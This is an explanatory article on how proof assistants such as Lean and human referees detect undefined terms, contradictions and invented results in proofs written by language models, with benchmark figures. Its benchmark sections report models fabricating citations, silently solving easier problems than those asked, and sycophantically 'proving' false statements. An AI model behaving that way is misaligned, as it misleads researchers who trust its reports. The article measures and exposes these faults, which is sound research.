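# Detecting contradictions and undefined terms in formal arguments written by language models

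## What makes an argument formal, consistent and fully defined?

A formal argument is a chain of statements in which every term has an exact meaning and every step follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Mathematical proofs come closest to this standard, and derivations in physics, economics and computer science aim for it with varying strictness. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many such arguments, which tend to look rigorous whether or not they are. A model may use a term that nobody has defined, cite a theorem that nobody has proved, start from assumptions that cannot all be true, or take a step that does not follow. Researchers check for these faults with programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules and with language models that read a proof much as a referee would.

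AI can now write formal proofs faster than people can read them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody will read all those lines, so confidence in them has to rest on mechanical checks and on knowing what the checks leave out.

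### The parts of a formal argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an argument as a collection of sentences in a formal language, one of which is the conclusion and the rest, if any, are premises. A formal language has a grammar so exact that each sentence has only one reading. English sentences can have more than one. For example, "n is even and m is odd or k is zero" has two readings, and in a formal language the writer would have to use brackets to choose one.

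Mathematical arguments use several kinds of premises. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof and may use in any later proof, such as "every whole number has a next one". A definition fixes the meaning of a new term using older ones. For example, a whole number is even if it equals a + a for some whole number a. A hypothesis is an assumption made only for the theorem at hand, such as "suppose n is even". Authors also cite results that somebody has already proved. Each inference step from the premises to the conclusion applies a rule. The best-known rule, *modus ponens*, derives B from A and "if A then B".

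A formal system consists of axioms and rules, chosen so that a program can always tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a program can then also decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof. Checking a proof written out in full is therefore routine for a computer, but finding a proof, or finding out that none exists, is much harder.

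### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs written by people or AI systems in a formal language. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples. Hales calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

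An author working in Lean first writes the formal statement, which is the claim in Lean's language, and then the proof. The proof is usually a series of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction" that fill in the details automatically. Each tactic must produce a proof term, an expression in Lean's small core language that spells out the proof. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "natural number" or "list of numbers", and treats a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the proof term has the type given by the formal statement.

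The kernel does only this last job. Lean's manual points out that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because every tactic's output goes through the kernel. The guide *What is the kernel?* lists the kernel's components, including operations for working out the type of an expression, a test of whether two expressions are equal by definition, and a map from names to the definitions, theorems and axioms behind them. It also cites the "de Bruijn criterion" for proof assistants of this design, under which a sceptic needs to trust only the small program that checks a proof, however complicated the search that produced it. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and check proofs a second time, which is worth doing because a kernel can also have bugs.

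According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. An accepted proof may also be incomplete, because an author can write the placeholder "sorry" where a piece is missing. Lean then compiles the file with a warning, treats the gap as an axiom and lets other theorems use it.

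### Five faults, with a made-up example

The short argument below is made up, and so are its terminology and its lemma.

> Let n be a positive integer with tame index below 1. Suppose n and n+1 are both even. By Halvorsen's parity lemma, 4 divides n²+n.

"Tame index" is an undefined term, so a reader cannot tell which numbers the argument is about.

Suppose someone fills the gap by defining the tame index of n as the number of its positive divisors. The definition is grammatical, and a proof assistant will accept it. But every positive integer is divisible by 1, so no number has a tame index below 1, and the argument now applies to no numbers. The author presumably meant something else by "tame index". An unintended definition is harder to spot than a missing one because the argument looks complete.

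Halvorsen's parity lemma is a cited result that does not exist. Software can look up an invented lemma the same way it looks up an undefined term, and it will find neither. An undefined term leaves a sentence without a definite meaning, whereas a sentence that rests on an invented lemma has a definite meaning and may well be true, but lacks support.

The two parity hypotheses contradict each other. Neighbouring even numbers lie 2 apart, so n and n+1 cannot both be even.

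That leaves the step that does not follow, and the example, oddly, does not contain one. If n = 2a and n+1 = 2b, then n²+n = n(n+1) = 4ab, which is a multiple of 4. A referee could check each line of that derivation, find every one correct and never notice that no such n exists. Strike out the parity hypotheses and the tame index, and the fault appears: "4 divides n²+n" does not follow from "n is a positive integer", since n = 1 gives 1²+1 = 2. A concrete case like this, in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails, is a countermodel. (With the parity hypotheses back in place, n = 1 is no longer a countermodel, because 1 is not even.)

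So the conclusion is false as a claim about all positive integers, while the implication from the two parity hypotheses to that same conclusion is a true theorem. In Lean its formal statement could read as follows, with the hypotheses in brackets and the conclusion after the last colon:

```
theorem parity (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (h1 : Even n) (h2 : Even (n + 1)) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 + n
```

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Here A is never true, so the implication holds for every n. Logicians call a theorem vacuous when it is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold at once. Replacing the conclusion with its opposite, "4 does not divide n²+n", gives another true theorem, and the kernel would also accept a correct proof of it.

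A proof assistant rejects undefined terms, missing lemmas and steps that do not follow, but it accepts a definition that differs from what the author meant and hypotheses that contradict each other, because both are well-formed and correct proofs can start from them. It also accepts a missing lemma if the author declares it as an axiom, and readers can then tell that the lemma is unproved only by checking the list of axioms.

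### Why a contradiction is worse than an ordinary error

An ordinary mistake spoils the conclusions that depend on it. A contradiction is worse because every statement whatever follows from it. Suppose that an argument contains both P and not-P, and let Q be any other statement. Then:

1. P or Q. (P holds, and an "or" statement holds as soon as one side does.)
2. Not P. (This is the other half of the contradiction.)
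3. Q. (One side of line 1 holds, and by line 2 it is not P.)

In the made-up argument, P is "n is even". P follows from the first parity hypothesis, and not-P follows from the second, because n is odd if n+1 is even. Q can be any statement, such as "4 divides n²+n", its negation, or "2 = 5".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits this argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. In the late fifteenth century, the Cologne School rejected the step that leads to line 3. Modern "paraconsistent" logics, which remain minority systems, also block the derivation, some because Q may have nothing to do with P. The encyclopedia's entry on classical logic gives a second derivation that doesn't use "or". If not-Q is added to the premises, P and not-P still both follow, so not-Q is false and Q follows. Lean and the other main proof assistants allow anything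 to be inferred from a contradiction.

A set of statements is consistent if no one can derive both a statement and its negation from it or, equivalently, if at least one statement does not follow from it. Whatever follows from some statements also follows from any larger set that contains them, so one contradictory pair among a hundred hypotheses makes the whole set inconsistent, and adding true premises does not fix this.

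Contradictory axioms can do more harm than contradictory hypotheses. Contradictory hypotheses make a single theorem vacuous. Nobody can apply that theorem, because its hypotheses cannot all hold, so it is more useless than dangerous unless readers mistake it for a real result. Contradictory axioms affect every proof that may use them. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example in which one line of code declares a false proposition as an axiom and the next derives 2 = 5 from it. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but it tracks which axioms each proof depends on.

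The same chapter gives a subtler example of a bad axiom, a principle from the theory of programming languages. It concerns functions that turn one list into another and work for lists of any type, such as the function that reverses a list. The principle is that applying such a function and then changing each element gives the same result as changing each element first. This is true of reversal. But Lean's standard axioms also permit a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. If a list's only element is not a number, and the change replaces each element with 42, then changing the element first gives the empty list, while applying the function first gives a list containing 42. The principle implies that these two lists are equal, so anyone who adds it to Lean as an axiom can prove anything.

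### Soundness and completeness

A derivation manipulates symbols according to rules. Truth depends on an interpretation, which fixes what the variables range over and what the terms refer to. An argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Two theorems connect derivation with validity. Soundness means that every derivable argument is valid, so correct steps never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Completeness is the converse, that every valid argument has a derivation. Kurt Gödel proved completeness in 1930 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

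Deriving a contradiction from a set of statements shows that the set is inconsistent. Finding a model, meaning an interpretation in which all the statements are true, shows that the set is consistent, and by completeness every consistent set of first-order statements has a model. A single number can be enough. For example, n = 6 shows that "n is even" and "n+1 is odd" are compatible. Similarly, the countermodel n = 1 proves that no derivation leads from "n is a positive integer" to "4 divides n²+n". Logic solvers and model finders automate the search for derivations and models.

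### Why no program settles every case

In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no program can correctly decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Alan Turing proved the same result independently. It follows that no program can always decide whether a sentence is consistent. A sentence S has a proof exactly when not-S is inconsistent, so a program that could decide consistency could also decide provability.

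Inconsistency is easier to confirm than consistency. A program can generate every derivation from a set of statements, and if the set is inconsistent, it will eventually find a contradiction. If the set is consistent, the search never ends, and no amount of time without a contradiction proves that none will come. Searching for a model at the same time helps when a finite model exists, but some consistent sets have only infinite ones. For example, "every number has a next one", "no two numbers have the same next one" and "0 comes next after no number" cannot all be true of a finite collection.

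Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. They concern systems of axioms, whereas completeness in the sense above is a property of the rules of logic. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its own language neither provable nor refutable. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, though a proof from outside the system is still possible. Gerhard Gentzen proved the standard axioms of arithmetic consistent using a stronger induction principle that those axioms cannot prove, so accepting his result requires accepting that principle.

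Some areas of mathematics nevertheless have a mechanical procedure that always gives an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel lists the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, the arithmetic of the real numbers with both, and Euclidean geometry. The parity hypotheses of the made-up argument belong to the first area because they can be written using only addition, as n = a + a and n + 1 = b + b. A program can therefore detect the conflict between them with certainty.

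The guarantee disappears when we add multiplication of whole numbers. Mathematicians often begin a theorem with "let x and y be integers such that" some polynomial equation holds. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four integer solutions, but x² + y² = 3 has none, so any theorem about its solutions is vacuous. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that no general method can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution. For any formal system that includes arithmetic and meets a mild condition of reliability, there are also equations that have no solutions but that the system cannot prove have none, so a theorem can be vacuous even when no proof in its own system shows it.

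## How often do language models invent terms and results or take unsound steps?

Language models often invent names when they write Lean without running it. In prose, they seem more often to present a claim as well known without proving it or citing a source. There is no single rate for either fault, because researchers have tested different models on different problems and counted different things as errors. Many of those models are also out of date.

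### Errors in Lean proofs

Invented library items are easy to count in Lean because the compiler reports unknown names. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) had experts count them for advanced algebra. The paper introduces two sets of 100 problems, FATE-H at the level of honours exams or graduate courses and FATE-X at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Each model wrote 64 complete Lean proofs per problem, with no chance to correct them. The best models proved 3 FATE-H theorems, and no model proved any in FATE-X.

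Nearly all the models worked out a proof in prose first and then translated it into Lean, so the two stages could be judged separately. Mathematicians read one prose proof per FATE-H problem and found 71 of 100 correct for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and 39 of 100 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised Lean prover from the same company. Lean experts then counted the errors in the Lean versions of those 110 correct proofs.

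| Kind of error | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Library item that does not exist or that the model misused | 35 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| Poor command of Lean's syntax, types or tactics | 36 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| Altered file header | not counted | 63 of 71 |
| Placeholders, endless repetition, unmatched brackets | 19 of 39 | 18 of 71 |
| Lean proof that departs from the prose proof | 3 of 39 | 0 of 71 |

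The first row overstates how much the models made up because it includes not only theorems that do not exist, but also wrong guesses at the names of real theorems and real theorems whose conclusions have a different form from the one the model expected.

The mathematics was right in all 110 cases, so most of these errors occurred in translation and leave the argument intact. The exceptions are in the last row. One FATE-H theorem is that sin 1° is algebraic, meaning it is a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prose proof correctly used roots of unity, but its Lean proof treated the real numbers as a finite extension of the rationals, which would make every real number algebraic, including π.

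*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and infinite processes. Its benchmark has 100 theorems from undergraduate textbooks and 100 from PhD qualifying exams. With eight attempts per theorem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the first group and 5% of the second, and no other model did better on either. Pu and colleagues sorted failed proofs into four kinds, using compiler messages and their own reading.

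The first kind is a reference to a library item that does not exist. Asked to prove that log |x| is harmonic away from the origin, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the name `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOn`, which is not in Mathlib. Mathlib does have `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOnNhd`, and that name appeared in the statement the model was supposed to prove. Pu and colleagues also count references to real theorems by short names that Lean could not find because the model had not opened the namespace containing them.

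A type error occurs when an expression has a different type from the one Lean expects. In one proof about signed measures, which can assign positive or negative values to sets, a smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 equated the total variation of a set B with the absolute value of B's measure. Lean rejects this equation because total variation can be infinite, so it has a different type from the absolute value, which is an ordinary real number. The equation is also false. If B consists of two points with measures +1 and −1, its measure is 0 and its total variation is 2. The type check happened to stop an unsound step, but the label "type error" doesn't show that the step was unsound.

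Incomplete proofs leave goals open or contain the placeholder "sorry". In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to construct a continuous function. It defined the right function but wrote "sorry" in place of the proof of continuity, which was the hard part. Syntax errors, the last kind, include using the reserved symbol λ as a variable name.

Pu and colleagues drew random samples of failed proofs from three models and give these counts:

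| Model | Undergraduate theorems | PhD-level theorems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 80 non-existent items or incomplete proofs | 78 non-existent items or incomplete proofs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 82 non-existent items or incomplete proofs | 62 non-existent items or incomplete proofs, 37 syntax errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no count in the text | 80 incomplete proofs |

The sample sizes are not stated, so the counts show which errors are most common but not how often each one occurs. Gemini's pattern is arguably the least harmful, since a "sorry" at least marks the gap.

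The same models did far better in prose than in Lean. GPT-5.5 rated 90 of 100 undergraduate proofs and 75 of 100 PhD-level proofs by Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as fully correct. In Lean, GLM-5.1 proved one undergraduate theorem and no PhD-level theorem in 32 attempts each. A language model is a less reliable judge than Lean's kernel, but judging errors could explain the whole difference only if nearly all the prose proofs rated correct were wrong.

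Both benchmarks measure first drafts. If a system that can run Lean on its own output invents a name, it gets an "unknown identifier" error and needs one more attempt. The low pass rates are also an outdated guide to what AI can prove in Lean. MA-ProofBench appeared in June 2026, and three months later Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Research proofs under expert review

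Compilers can't check proofs written in prose, so the best evidence comes from mathematicians who read the proofs closely. The First Proof project has organised such readings. Its founders collect problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and have no published solutions. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February, with the answers encrypted online. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and warns in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

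Nobody formally graded that first batch. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems, and says they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to the article, such output is hard to check because models cite real results as if they were stronger than they are and make crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations.

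*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) replaced the informal discussion with refereeing. It tested four systems on ten new problems in late May and early June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and assemble the results. ProofCouncil, from a team centred on ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault, which left 39 proofs. Thirty mathematicians refereed them, with two or three assigned to each proof, without knowing which system wrote it.

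For seven of the ten problems, the editors rated at least one proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right. The referees also recorded problems with citations, which are totaled below.

| System | Proofs | With a wrong, non-supporting or invented citation | With a relevant work left out |
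|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 12 | 15 |

With a single prompt, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced three times as many proofs with bad citations as either harness built on it, ProofCouncil or UCLA. The harnesses tried to check citations, so the difference may be real, but the test had only ten problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and UCLA cost $4,799, compared with $117 for the single prompt. Momus is harder to compare because timeouts corrupted parts of its run.

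Referees found an invented reference in at most 12 of the 39 proofs, since the column also counts real papers that do not support the claim. Checking only that a cited paper exists would miss this second kind of error. One ChatGPT proof, for example, credited a smooth embedding of a Möbius band to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction is less smooth than the proof required. A later paper by Halpern and Weaver does contain the result.

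These faults hardly affect the pass rate. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Two proofs passed under this rule even though they reproduced a published argument by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels, without citing it.

Abouzaid and colleagues do not count unsound steps, but they report that the proofs tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Momus clearly failed on two problems. On one, it attempted to prove the opposite of the right answer. On the other, it applied Schwartz's theorem about Möbius bands, which requires maps that preserve distances, to maps that do not.

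*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports 24 errors that referees found across 16 of the second-batch proofs. This cannot be used as an error rate because the researchers selected the proofs to test proof checkers. They entirely excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept 13 flawed proofs and only 3 correct ones.

### Premises that nobody proved

The mathematicians who contributed the first batch of questions had also tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and wrote a short postmortem for each. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures in those postmortems into four kinds.

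1. In a fabricated citation, the model makes up a paper or a lemma. Answers to a question in algebraic topology cited lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist.
2. In a smuggled premise, the model asserts a substantial claim without proof or source, as if it were background knowledge.
3. In a silent reformulation, it solves an easier problem and presents the result as an answer to the original. One question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and forbade building that distribution into the process's rules. The model's answer did exactly that.
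4. In a local-to-global gap, each piece of a construction works but the model never checks that the pieces fit together.

A language model answered Martin Hairer's question about a random field from quantum physics incorrectly because it presented a false premise as an established result. The question asks whether two probability distributions are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events, and the correct answer is no. The model began by claiming that one of them is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood distribution, and called this a fundamental result. The claim is false in three dimensions, the case Hairer asked about. The rest of the argument followed correctly from that claim.

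The postmortems do not record how often each failure occurred, so Banerjee and Bhattacharjee ran a small test. They generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and by then old model, on three of the ten questions. None reached a correct answer. The study's own author audited the proofs manually and found at least one smuggled premise in every proof and no citation that was definitely fabricated.

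The second finding is weaker than it sounds. The proofs contained 22 citations, and a program matched 16 of them to real papers. It counted a match if one author's surname or half the words in the title agreed, which does not show that the paper contains the cited result. The other six remained unresolved, including a set of lecture notes that the author could not find. Testing one weak model on three questions also cannot show that smuggled premises are generally more common than fabricated citations, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee acknowledge that stronger models may fail differently.

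The prose proofs in FATE contain the same fault, though Jiang and colleagues do not count it separately. One FATE-X problem asks for a proof that certain symmetries of number fields have infinitely many conjugates. DeepSeek-R1 cited a "theorem" that is equivalent to the problem itself. Another problem asks for a proof that a particular ring is Gorenstein, a technical condition in algebra. Every proof the experts examined, including four attempts by DeepSeek-R1, relied on the same false criterion. Agreement between runs of a model, or between related models, is therefore poor evidence that a premise is true.

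### Unsupported inferences in proofs about algorithms

Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, counted errors in a more applied field. Finding the exact best route for a robot is often too hard, so engineers use faster algorithms and prove how close the resulting route is to the best one, for example that it is at most 1.5 times as long. The paper's benchmark has 34 such proof tasks from 11 published papers. Yang and colleagues removed the names of well-known algorithms because a familiar name could prompt a model to reproduce a proof from its training data.

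The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5, for a total of 136 attempts at each level of help. GPT-5.2 graded all the proofs, including its own, by comparing them with the published ones. Four people checked its grading and used what they found to refine its instructions. In the table, a lemma is a helper result from the original paper, and the ratio is the figure the proof should reach.

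| Help given to the model | Successful proofs | Unsupported inferences | Inserted assumptions | Non-standard results without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 136 | 160 | 61 | 12 |
| Lemmas | 48 of 136 | 136 | 45 | 8 |
| Ratio | 36 of 136 | 166 | 57 | 22 |
| Lemmas and ratio | 55 of 136 | 129 | 45 | 8 |

An unsupported inference has the form "since A, therefore B", where A is not enough to establish B, and it was the most frequent error at every level of help. In a typical case, the model applied a lemma without checking its conditions. The categories overlap somewhat. When the model had no help, for instance, the counts for the seven kinds of logical error add up to 290, while Yang and colleagues give a total of 272.

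Whether the lemmas reduced the rate of unsupported inferences depends on whether the rate is measured per attempt or per failed proof. With lemmas, the number of unsupported inferences fell from 160 to 136, or from about 1.2 to 1.0 per attempt. But Yang and colleagues set out to explain the failed proofs, and the number of those also fell, from 115 to 88. If the judge analysed all the failed proofs and no others, unsupported inferences rose from about 1.4 to 1.5 per failed proof.

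### Errors in pure logic

An error in a research proof may come from missing knowledge or from bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tried to test reasoning separately from knowledge. Most tasks in their benchmark, ProofGrid, use a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. It covers propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The symbols have no outside meaning, so a model doesn't need to remember library names or cite literature. A program checks each proof, ignoring minor slips of notation, and identifies the first real error.

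Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards on ProofGrid tasks. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 fell to 22% and its smaller o4-mini to 6%, though o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which contestants give only final answers. No model solved the most difficult tasks.

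Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote an invalid inference in the middle of a proof and then correctly rejected the same inference when given it on its own. Unsound steps therefore do not come only from gaps in a model's knowledge of mathematics or the rules of logic.

### Proofs of false statements

Researchers can measure how often models produce faulty proofs by asking them to prove statements known to be false. Any such proof must contain an error, so the researchers don't need to locate it. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, had a language model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each became false but stayed plausible. One original problem asks for all functions on large whole numbers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). Only the zero function does, but the altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function also satisfies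 the equation.

A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the altered problems, and 501 remained. A second reviewer looked at 100 of them and found two that were too easy to recognise as false and one that might be true. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response claimed to prove the false statement, with five votes per response. It agreed with human labels on 95% of a test set of 240. The table gives, for five of the eleven models, the percentage of false statements each claimed to prove. The last two columns split the proof problems by whether the model had solved the original, true version.

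| Model | All 501 problems | 318 proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 38.4 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

GPT-5 was more than twice as likely to "prove" a false statement when it could not solve the original problem. This is a concern for research, where people are most likely to consult a model about problems they cannot solve themselves. Inability does not fully explain the false proofs, since even Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, disproved the great majority of the false statements when asked to. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the models were deferring to the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Changes to the prompt and extra training reduced it but did not remove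 it.

Some responses proved the true original statement instead of the false one, in some cases without telling the user about the change. BrokenMath does not count these as sycophantic, though a user could easily mistake one for a proof of the false statement. (Translators into Lean can do something similar, known as silent correction.) A later benchmark, BrokenArXiv, has a separate category for responses that change the statement. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), BrokenArXiv takes its false claims from current research, such as conjectures that a new paper has just disproved.

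### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main counts have little in common beyond being counts of errors:

| Measurement | Count | Out of | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE, non-existent or misused library items | 105 | 110 Lean proofs with correct mathematics | Lean experts |
| First Proof, second batch, bad citations | 12 | all 39 prose proofs | expert referees |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, smuggled premises | 8 | 8 prose proofs, none correct | the study's own author |
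| Yang and colleagues, unsupported inferences without help | 160 | about 115 failed proofs | GPT-5.2, with human checks |
| ProofGrid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures | 6% | all proofs in one easier task | a program |
| BrokenMath, GPT-5's "proofs" | 28.5% | all 501 false statements | GPT-5-mini |

The FATE experts looked only at mathematically correct proofs, and Yang and colleagues looked mainly at failed ones, so neither figure is the chance that a new proof contains the fault. Averaging the figures would also mix different units, since one proof can contain several unsupported inferences but counts only once as a "proof" of a false statement.

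The papers also categorize errors differently. For example, one model called a false claim about Hairer's question a fundamental result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee class this as a smuggled premise. Yang and colleagues could have classed it as an inserted assumption, an uncited result or an unsupported inference. Under FATE's scheme for prose it would be a "hallucination", which means an explicit false statement there but a problem with a library item in the Lean half of FATE.

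A model's proofs can be correct much less often on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's prose proofs were correct for 95% of the problems in FATE's easiest set, 71% in FATE-H and 33% in FATE-X. The task also matters, since the FATE-X figure rose to 43% when Jiang and colleagues asked for a prose proof without any Lean.

### What newer models have changed

Several of these figures describe models that their makers have long since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used in the eight-proof test, was already far behind the best models when Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested it. GPT-5 did best in BrokenMath and GPT-5.2 did best in the unaided path-planning test, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and newer models. The old percentages are not reliable estimates for the new models, whose rates could be higher or lower. Stronger models solve more problems, and in BrokenMath the models that solved more also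 tended to produce fewer false proofs, but people also give stronger models harder problems.

First Proof's third batch, published on 14 October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these results with the second batch's, because the problems and the grading rules both changed. Proofs with minor, easily corrected errors could pass the third batch, so the number of passes may exceed the number of flawless proofs.

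*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the older, second-batch problems, while Danus passed seven, Codex six and Plain four. One of Ansatz's passes was for a partial result, and a language model, not a panel of referees, verified the other nine. The human solutions had been public since June.

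## How can software detect a term or cited result that does not exist?

Lean keeps a list of every name that a file or its imports declare, and it rejects any name that is not on the list. This check exposed the non-existent library items in FATE and MA-ProofBench. It is quick and doesn't require understanding the mathematics, but it misses some bad terms. Prose has no such list, so tools that check it have to look for definitions in the text and for cited results in the literature.

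### How Lean looks up a name

A program called the elaborator translates what an author writes into the core language that the kernel checks, as The Lean Language Reference's *Terms* explains. It first has to settle what each name refers to. Many names in Lean have prefixes, called namespaces, that group related items. For example, `Nat.divisors` is the item `divisors` in the namespace `Nat`, and an author who "opens" `Nat` can write just `divisors`. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers*, the elaborator searches in this order:

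1. local variables, such as the n in "let n be a positive integer", with the closest first
2. helper definitions inside the current declaration
3. variables that the author declared for a whole section of the file
4. names in the current namespace or one that encloses it
5. names in other namespaces that the author has opened

An earlier match takes precedence over a later one, so a local variable silently hides a library item with the same name. If two opened namespaces both contain the name, Lean tries both items and keeps the one that fits the context. It reports an error if both fit or neither does.

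When Lean can't match a name to anything, it reports an "unknown identifier". The Lean Language Reference's *lean.unknownIdentifier* explains that this error means that no possible reading of the name worked. For example, if namespaces A and B are open, "unknown identifier x" means that Lean could use none of x, A.x and B.x. The item may still exist, because the author may have forgotten to import the file that contains it or left out its prefix. Code editors for Lean suggest similar names, including some from files that the author has not imported. The error message does not include these suggestions, so a language model that sees only the message has to search the library to find out whether it invented a lemma or forgot an import.

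Once Lean has found a name, it checks the name's type, so it also catches terms and lemmas that exist but are misused. Mathlib's `Even` applies to numbers and other things that can be added, so Lean rejects `Even (n < 3)`, which applies it to an inequality. A lemma's type includes its hypotheses, so to apply a lemma about even numbers to n, an author must supply a proof that n is even. Lean won't accept a proof that n is positive instead.

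Here is the made-up argument from the first section with its undefined term and its invented lemma:

```
theorem parity (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (ht : tameIndex n < 1)
    (h1 : Even n) (h2 : Even (n + 1)) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 + n :=
  halvorsen_parity n h1 h2
```

Lean finds no `tameIndex` among the local variables or in the library, so it rejects the statement. If the author deletes the hypothesis that uses `tameIndex`, Lean reaches the last line and reports that `halvorsen_parity` is unknown. Neither check detects that the parity hypotheses contradict each other.

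### What makes a definition legitimate

A model that can run Lean may respond to the first error by adding a definition of `tameIndex`. The name is then on the list, so the software also has to check how it was added. Logicians ask a definition to meet two conditions. It should be eliminable, meaning that the new term can be replaced with older ones wherever it occurs. It should also be conservative, meaning that any statement that doesn't contain the new term and can be proved using the definition can also be proved without it.

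Suppose the model defines the tame index of n as the number of positive divisors of n. "Tame index below 1" then becomes "fewer than one positive divisor", so the term is eliminable. The definition is also conservative. If a proof uses it to reach a conclusion that does not mention the tame index, replacing "tame index" with "number of positive divisors" on every line gives a proof of the same conclusion without the definition. Every step still follows, and the definition becomes the trivial statement that the number of positive divisors equals itself. Such a definition therefore cannot introduce a contradiction. The equation 2 = 5 does not mention the tame index, so any proof of it that used the definition could be rewritten without it.

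An axiom can look like a definition. An example is "the tame index of n is the natural number t(n) such that 2·t(n) = n". For n = 1 this gives 2·t(1) = 1, so 1 is even. This false statement uses only terms that existed before the supposed definition, so the definition is not conservative, and it makes the whole system inconsistent. The error is using the phrase "the natural number such that" without proving that every n has such a number.
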